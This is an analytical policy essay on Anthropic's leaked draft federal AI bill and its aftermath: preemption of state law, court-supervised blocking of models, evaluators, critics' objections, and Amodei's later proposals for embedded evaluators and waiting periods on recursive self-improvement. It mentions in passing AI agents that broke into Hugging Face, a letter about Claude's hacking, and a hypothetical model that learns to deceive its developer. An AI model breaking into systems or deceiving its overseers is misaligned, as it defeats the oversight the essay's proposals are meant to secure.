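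There is less evidence that the draft is meant to burden rivals. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. If each evaluation cost $5 million, two a year would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, and about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's. But the companies Anthropic most needs to beat are OpenAI and Google, which could pay for evaluations as easily as it could. If Anthropic wanted to burden them, it would want demanding, licensed evaluators, because it has already agreed to let outsiders in and would have less to change. Cheap, self-certified evaluators would make compliance easier for those rivals. And if the draft has no spending test, it would exempt well-funded rivals with little revenue.

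Both charges could still be true of different parts of the bill. The text best fits the reading that Anthropic proposed to make everyone do roughly what it already did, and to make it hard for officials to demand more. Safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluations would require little extra from Anthropic, since it had voluntarily adopted similar practices. The limits on blocking would protect it if a hostile administration targeted it again.

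A sincere company might propose the same thing, though. If Anthropic believes that its practices are good and that the June export-control order was unjust, it would want a law that spreads the practices and prevents such orders. Amodei has noted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for any of the company's costly decisions. For example, Anthropic supports export controls that keep advanced chips from China, which may be the right policy even though it also helps Anthropic against Chinese competitors.

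Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gives another reason for suspicion, because investors pay more for a company whose products the government cannot easily stop. Mowshowitz mentioned the filing alongside the dispute but did not connect the two. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the draft's outside evaluators, low computing threshold and court-supervised blocking all appeared in some form in the June framework.

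### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin soon extended his criticism from the bill to Anthropic itself. He listed nine things the company had done over the previous year that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings about AI, ending with the draft bill. Amodei answered him at length on X within about a week. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange, thought the central question was what kind of company Anthropic is.

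| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarized it |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks; heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business, which began before he called for slower progress |
| A new version of its voluntary safety policy, without the promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control; a weaker compliance framework | Necessary for flexibility |
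| The letter to Congress about Claude's hacking; a comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Could have been handled better |

In response, Amodei called Calvin constructive and honest, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day". He agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes and took responsibility for them. But as Mowshowitz read him, Amodei did not think this record was clearly worse than it should be, because a company that never makes such mistakes is probably too cautious.

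Then he gave a list of his own, of decisions from the same year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer:

- its work on SB 53 and other state laws, when AI regulation was unpopular;
- strict safeguards against biological misuse;
- delaying the release of Mythos;
- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
- its dispute with the Pentagon;
- supporting export controls, and refusing to sell to companies based in China;
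- publishing long reports on its models;
- giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The biological safeguards are probably the clearest example of a safety decision that can cost Anthropic business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results when it tested how much its models could help someone make a weapon, and had blocked what looked like real attempts. A filter strict enough to stop those people will also block some legitimate biologists, who can take their business to a competitor. Amodei argued that decisions like this far outweighed the ones Calvin had listed.

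Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot through these decisions, and didn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence of what the company would give up by choice. A company that delays a model because it can't release it safely deserves credit, but less than one that had an easy alternative.

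A good overall record also does not answer an objection to a particular bill. If Congress passed the draft, the law would bind every developer for years, whatever Anthropic had done about biology. The three episodes Amodei conceded all favored Anthropic. In the letter, Anthropic played down its own model's behavior; the comment justified staying in the lead; and the draft limited the government's power over companies like Anthropic. Honest mistakes should sometimes go against a company's interests. But Calvin was looking for mistakes that favored Anthropic, so his list can't establish how often it made mistakes that went against the company.

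### The "race to the top"

Amodei thought many of Calvin's complaints were really about Anthropic's longstanding strategy, which he calls the "race to the top". The idea is that Anthropic builds powerful AI and shows that a company can do so responsibly. Customers, employees and governments then expect more from the rest of the industry, so competitors have to follow. Amodei says this is "hugely more effective" if the company setting the example is at the frontier, because nobody would copy the safety practices of a company with mediocre models.

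On this view, the chips and the computing deals are part of the safety strategy, since Anthropic needs them to stay ahead. There is some evidence that the strategy works. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, responded favorably to Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress. They might have ignored it if it had come from the head of a company they had already beaten. But approval of a principle has not always led to better practice. xAI, which Musk owns, still met California's law with a cursory safety framework.

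The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio rejected the premise shortly before the leak. On October 8, Hashim's publication, Transformer, ran an interview or article featuring him with the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." People who give such advice usually object that staying at the frontier changes a company. Training the best models takes enormous investment, and investors expect a return. A company that has agreed to buy $500 billion of computing power has to sell a great deal of AI to pay for it, and every month that a regulator keeps a model off the market makes this harder. Amodei's answer is that the deals came before his call for slower progress. That means he wasn't being hypocritical when he signed them, but Anthropic still has to pay for the computing power.

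Anthropic's example can also lower the standard for other companies. Calvin described Anthropic as the first company to add a weaker compliance framework to its safety policy. Competitors that follow Anthropic's lead can copy that framework too, and they have more reason to because it saves them trouble.

The draft bill is a more direct test of the strategy than the chip team is. Anthropic's position at the frontier was supposed to bring it influence in Washington, and it used that influence in the draft. A race to the top in legislation would mean asking for more than the strongest serious bill, so that OpenAI and Google would look bad for asking for less. Anthropic did this with its computing threshold and its support for a power to block models. But it asked for less than Obernolte and Trahan had already put in a bipartisan bill when it came to evaluators, the speed of a block and the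 power to update the rules.

Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", and he did not conclude that Anthropic was no better than its competitors. If making AI safe mostly takes competent people who care about the problem, then Anthropic needs to fix some sloppy operations and probably can. If the problem is much harder than that, he thought the outlook was grim for everyone, including Anthropic. Amodei and his critics disagree partly about how hard the problem is, and listing sacrifices or failures can't settle that question.

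## Anthropic's promise to revise the draft, and its position since

On October 18, two days after Politico published the draft, Cimino promised in a statement on X that Anthropic would rewrite some of it. Cimino was clearest about preemption. Amodei went further in an essay on November 30 and in a post on X around December 6. By then Anthropic had still not published a revised text.

### What Cimino promised

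Cimino sorted the criticism into four subjects: preemption, blocking models, risk thresholds and updates. His answers on the first three, and a remark about the ideas in Amodei's September essay, vary considerably in how much they commit Anthropic to.

| Subject | What Cimino wrote | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Anthropic plans to update the wording, so that states clearly keep a role in evaluator standards and in a lab's capacity to shut down a model | A commitment, with no date |
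| Commerce's burden in court | The bar can't be so high that officials never use the power | Open to discussion |
| Threshold of 50 people or $1 billion | It is "probably time to re-evaluate" it | Open, leaning toward a change |
| Slowing the pace of AI | Anthropic is still working on "if or how" to turn the ideas into policy | Undecided |

It is unclear how much of the draft Anthropic committed to change. According to the statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, the new wording would "better match the intentions" of the June framework, so Cimino was describing a drafting fault rather than a change of policy. Meeting the framework's strict conditions for preemption would require changes beyond the two areas Cimino named, but he introduced them with "such as", so they may not be a complete list.

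Both areas can also be read narrowly or broadly. A role in "standards for independent evaluators" might let Illinois decide who is qualified to evaluate a model, or which tests an evaluator must run. A role in regulating a lab's "capacity to shut down a model" might only let a state require a working off switch. The state would then still be unable to order anyone to use it, because the draft barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Critics objected more to that bar than to any uncertainty about off switches, and Cimino didn't say whether Anthropic would remove it.

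He accepted that the blocking power had to be usable but didn't name any wording he would change. He didn't address Calvin's objection that the judge would have to consider the harm of an order but not the harm of refusing one. He also didn't explain what "imminent" should mean or say whether judges should give Commerce's findings any weight.

The closest he came to offering a second change was on the threshold, but lowering the number alone would achieve little. A model that could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus was already well over the old threshold, and Commerce would struggle to show that the danger was imminent. Even if Anthropic cut the threshold to 10 people or $100 million, Commerce would probably have trouble showing that the agents that broke into Hugging Face met it, because they did so little damage.

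Mowshowitz gave Cimino credit for addressing specific concerns "on the margin", but thought he had not understood, or at least not acknowledged, the central problem with the draft and with the decision to circulate it. If Mowshowitz is right about the decision, better wording can't fully repair the damage, because congressional staff have already seen what Anthropic was prepared to ask for. A stricter text could change that impression, but only among people who saw it. The original went to a few offices and then leaked publicly. If Anthropic sent the revision privately to the same offices, most of Congress would know only the leaked version.

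### The November essay

Six weeks after Cimino's statement, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gave what he called an early outline of possible legislation. It listed five elements that he said an effective law should contain at a minimum. Two of them, risk assessments and outside testing, resemble parts of the draft. The other three are ideas about pacing that had been too new for the draft: embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and some control over the pace of the whole industry.

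| Subject | The draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Published safety plans, and an outside evaluation every 180 days | An assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally |
| Who tests the models | Registered evaluators that certify themselves | Government agencies, organizations they license, or both |
| Grounds for a block | A foreseeable, imminent risk from three listed dangers, above a fixed size | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
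| Procedure for a block | Commerce petitions a federal court | "A well-defined administrative process" |
| Embedded evaluators | Not included | Required at every frontier company |
| Recursive self-improvement | Provisions on automated research, which is not itself a ground for blocking | A speed limit, possibly a waiting period |
| Pace of the industry | Not included | Legislation to moderate it |
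| State law | A federal ceiling on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Mainly a federal floor |
| Liability | Common-law liability stays | Existing liability stays |

The comparison favors the essay a little, because the essay is a set of principles and the draft was 37 pages of legislative language. Asking for a strong standard is easier than writing one that will hold up under review by lawyers and a committee. But several of the differences are too large to be explained by format.

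### Assessments, evaluators and the power to block

The first principle would make companies examine a model earlier. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, along with mandatory disclosure of serious incidents. Key sensitive information would go to evaluators, regulators or both.

Suppose an evaluator working under the draft finishes an assessment on January 10, 2027. The company starts training a new model on January 20 and begins using it for its own research on April 1. The next outside assessment might not come until July 9, when the model would have been in use for more than three months. Under Amodei's principle, the company would have to assess the risk on both January 20 and April 1.

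The first of those assessments would partly be a forecast, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But some dangers depend on how a company trains a model, and an assessor can check for those in advance. For example, an assessment before OpenAI trained the models behind the Hugging Face break-in could have covered which systems the models would be able to reach.

The second principle reverses the part of the draft that Bullock disliked most. Amodei, as quoted by Stanton, wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organizations they license, so evaluators could no longer declare themselves qualified. Licensing would also partly address the complaint that Commerce could never update the rules, because an agency that issues licenses can usually tighten the conditions for keeping one. Congress would still have to give the agency that power explicitly and decide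 who chooses and pays the evaluators.

The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". That last phrase could include chemical weapons, which the draft left out of its list of dangers.

Amodei also described the power to block in much looser terms, saying the government should be able to stop a commercial release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. The draft already covered training and internal use, so the change is in the standard. Commerce would apparently not have to show that a disaster was imminent or that the danger fell into one of three listed categories. However, the meaning of "unacceptable" would depend on the statute, and a later bill could define it with the same figures as the draft.

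The phrase "administrative process" may signal a bigger change. In an ordinary administrative process, an agency gathers evidence, hears from the company, decides and gives its reasons, and a court reviews the decision afterward. If so, Amodei had moved from the draft's procedure, in which Commerce must persuade a judge before anything happens, toward the one in the FRONTIER Act. But Congress could also require an agency to follow such a process and then go to court for the order. Either arrangement could serve Amodei's stated aim of avoiding "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which had been Anthropic's complaint about the export-control order in June.

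The third principle would put evaluators inside every frontier company, with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. To make full use of them, a bill would have to let them warn the government as soon as they found a danger, without first finishing a report or getting the company's permission. The draft's 72-hour deadline started when an assessment was completed, which would make little sense for evaluators who work inside the company every day.

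### The waiting period

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which needs no human involvement. He suggested a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He didn't propose to stop developers from using AI to work faster, as they already do.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) report that he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compared to a control rod that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. They tested the idea in the latest model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

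The delay is so short because research continues during the wait. The company keeps using its best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the older model advances research at 80 percent of the new one's speed, the company does 48 days' worth of the new model's research in a 60-day wait, so it loses 12 days. The delay grows over several generations of models, but much more slowly than the total waiting time.

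In September Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. Their figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed from beginning to end, so the exact number of days deserves little weight. But they find a short delay because a wait slows progress only slightly when the previous AI is nearly as good, and that would hold in most models.

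The strongest reply is that a waiting period can be useful even if it does not delay superintelligence for long. According to 凤凰网, the purpose is to let companies and regulators finish safety tests while capabilities are rising quickly. If a model has learned to deceive its developer, it is better to find out before the model helps design its successor. On this view, the wait should be as long as good testing takes. An evaluation that needs six weeks would fit into 60 days but not into 14.

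A law would have to settle some awkward details. If the clock starts when training ends, a company might use a half-trained version for research before then. A company that improves its models through frequent small updates could argue that no single update was a significant advance. Much research also serves more than one purpose, as when a way to make training more stable could help both safety and capabilities. Embedded evaluators could judge some of these cases as they came up, which is one reason Amodei's third and fourth principles would work better together.

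The fifth principle, pacing the industry, is the least developed. Stanton reports that Amodei wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance. In his December post, as 凤凰网 translates it, he described this as pacing based on safety blocks. That suggests he wants the government to slow companies down by holding back models that are not yet safe enough, without a fixed limit on yearly progress. If so, the fifth principle depends heavily on the second, because how strictly officials used the power to block models would determine the pace.

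Slower progress in the United States could let Chinese companies catch up, so Amodei proposed slowing them too. He wanted strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to remote data centers, and better protection for model weights and algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backed three bills for this purpose, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. By contrast, Amodei offered only an outline for the safety of frontier models.

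### A floor for the states

The essay departs most clearly from the draft on state law. Amodei wrote that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (also quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Illinois, for example, could keep its yearly audits and make them stricter.

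This also went beyond the company's June summary, in which Anthropic had accepted preemption in return for a strong enough federal law. In November, Amodei wanted states to be able to add to even a strong federal law, citing the urgency of the situation.

The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions. The obvious candidate is the power to suspend a model, because the argument for a single national authority is strongest there. If Anthropic kept that exception, it could honestly call the new bill a floor, but the bill would still contain the provision that Calvin and Hashim thought most dangerous.

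Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about the floor and wanted only the narrowest preemption, limited to specific matters that federal law already covered. He would allow more preemption for ordinary regulation, such as rules on content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but none for frontier models. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act do almost the opposite, leaving child safety to the states and preempting state rules on catastrophic risk. The bills' approach is politically easier, since few members of Congress want to tell voters that they struck down a law protecting children. But a state has more reason to keep its powers over a danger that is changing quickly than over one that legislators have understood for years.

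Amodei's position on liability changed less. He wrote that regulation should not replace or weaken existing tort law, and that a company should not escape liability merely by complying with AI legislation. The draft had also kept common-law liability. He wanted companies to pay for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. If a terrorist used a model in an attack that did $100 million of damage, and a jury found the developer 30 percent at fault, the developer would owe $30 million. In some states, a victim can collect the full sum from any one of those responsible, so a federal rule that copied Amodei's wording could reduce what some victims recover, although he presented his position as consistent with existing law. A bill could avoid this problem by leaving liability out.

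### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei announced two new voluntary steps in the essay. Under one of them, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. He called this an experiment and a "first small step". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed for the law.

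The second step was probably the greater sacrifice. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei was prepared to extend it. He argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it was telling new shareholders that training of its next model would start late.

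Anthropic had meanwhile begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September. Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate government initiative, recommended similar steps across the industry.

These measures show that Anthropic is willing to accept some of what it wants to impose on others. They are a poor substitute for the law, as Amodei argued. Even if Anthropic and most of its competitors behaved safely, he wrote, one company that refused could put the public at risk. Longer voluntary waits are also harder to keep, because each extra day gives competitors a larger advantage. That may be why Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself, although it wanted 60 to 90 days for everyone.

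### Reactions to the essay

The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the voluntary wait. In September he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. Häggström (2026), who wanted the driver to stop the car, revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

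He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all capabilities work stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 14-day wait is less than half of that because their model assumes the work continues. Both criticisms are stronger objections to the 14-day wait as a way to slow AI down than to the experiment itself. In two weeks, Anthropic could learn whether it can keep its own researchers from using a new model and which exceptions they ask for, both of which it would need to know to write a workable law.

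Mowshowitz objected to the essay's reasoning. Amodei believes that careful developers and good government can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz called this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and thought Amodei had asserted it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepted that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but not that they would do the same for much more capable ones. The five principles might be nearly enough if Amodei is right, but if Mowshowitz is, companies could follow all five and still build something that nobody can control.

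Conservatives had a different complaint. Terry (2026) wrote in National Review, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and described him as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company. That description is fair but incomplete. The reception varied with the proposal, and Mowshowitz, who had severely criticized the October draft, supported the essay on both preemption and liability.

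The principles will also need votes. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in November that AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Republicans might be willing to work with Democrats on safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto whatever passed, so supporters would need enough votes to override the veto.

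A federal floor that leaves most state AI rules in place gives President Trump little reason to sign the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a large number of Republicans would have to vote to override. A bill that follows Amodei's principles might therefore fail where one with a narrow ceiling would pass. The argument for taking that risk is that the state laws stay in force if the bill fails.

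### The December post

Amodei returned to the leaked draft around December 6 in a long post on X, which 凤凰网 translated in full. He wrote that the text was "too broad on preemption", that he had not read it, and that he took responsibility for it. He also said that Anthropic should not have made the document look like a complete bill.

This was a plainer admission than any the company had made before. In October Cimino had only called the preemption wording imprecise, which meant it could still express the right policy. The company now accepted that the wording was too broad, and so would take away powers that states should have kept, as critics had been saying for seven weeks.

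Amodei had not read the draft, so his own essays are a better guide to what he wants than the leaked text. That is less of an excuse for the company, because the draft came from the team that deals with Congress. Lawmakers had good reason to treat it as Anthropic's position, especially after the spokesperson confirmed it.

The post was a reply to a critic whom 凤凰网 does not name. Amodei thanked the critic and the critic's colleagues for working toward strong guardrails on AI, but strongly disagreed with a claim about what Anthropic would do in future and with the critic's account of its past. The thanks suggest that the critic works for an organization that campaigns for AI safety laws. Calvin would fit that description, but so would many others, and Amodei had already answered him in October.

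In his reply about the future, Amodei listed the five elements of the November essay, again with federal law mainly as a floor, and wrote that Anthropic would support what it had said it would support. He left room for disagreement about how to implement each measure and about its political chances. He expected the coming months to be busy for AI legislation and planned to be closely involved himself, in the states as well as in Washington.

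### No revised text by December 6

Seven weeks after Cimino's statement, Anthropic had not published the new preemption language or announced a date for it. The company may have shown a revision privately to congressional offices, as it did with the original. No member of Congress had introduced the draft in either form, so it had no sponsor or bill number.

Amodei's December post suggests another way Anthropic could keep its promise. According to 凤凰网, he said that the company would support state and federal bills that fit its framework, or try to have existing bills amended. This approach wouldn't require a revised draft, and it would avoid the mistake Amodei had just admitted to, of giving lawmakers something that looked finished. But it would be harder to check whether Anthropic had kept its promise, because companies often request amendments privately, whereas anyone could compare a revised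 draft with the original.

The FRONTIER Act is the most obvious bill to start with, though Anthropic had not publicly endorsed it by December 6. The bill is already close to the November principles on two of the points where the draft was weakest, because it requires licensed evaluators and lets the government block a model through a procedure set out in law. But it has no waiting period and does not require evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

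Preemption is the harder problem. Anthropic could hardly support the bill's permanent federal ceiling unchanged and still say federal law should mainly be a floor. It could ask Obernolte and Trahan to let states set stricter rules, but Obernolte joined the deal because of preemption. If the sponsors have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, that would be a natural time for Anthropic to say which changes it wants.
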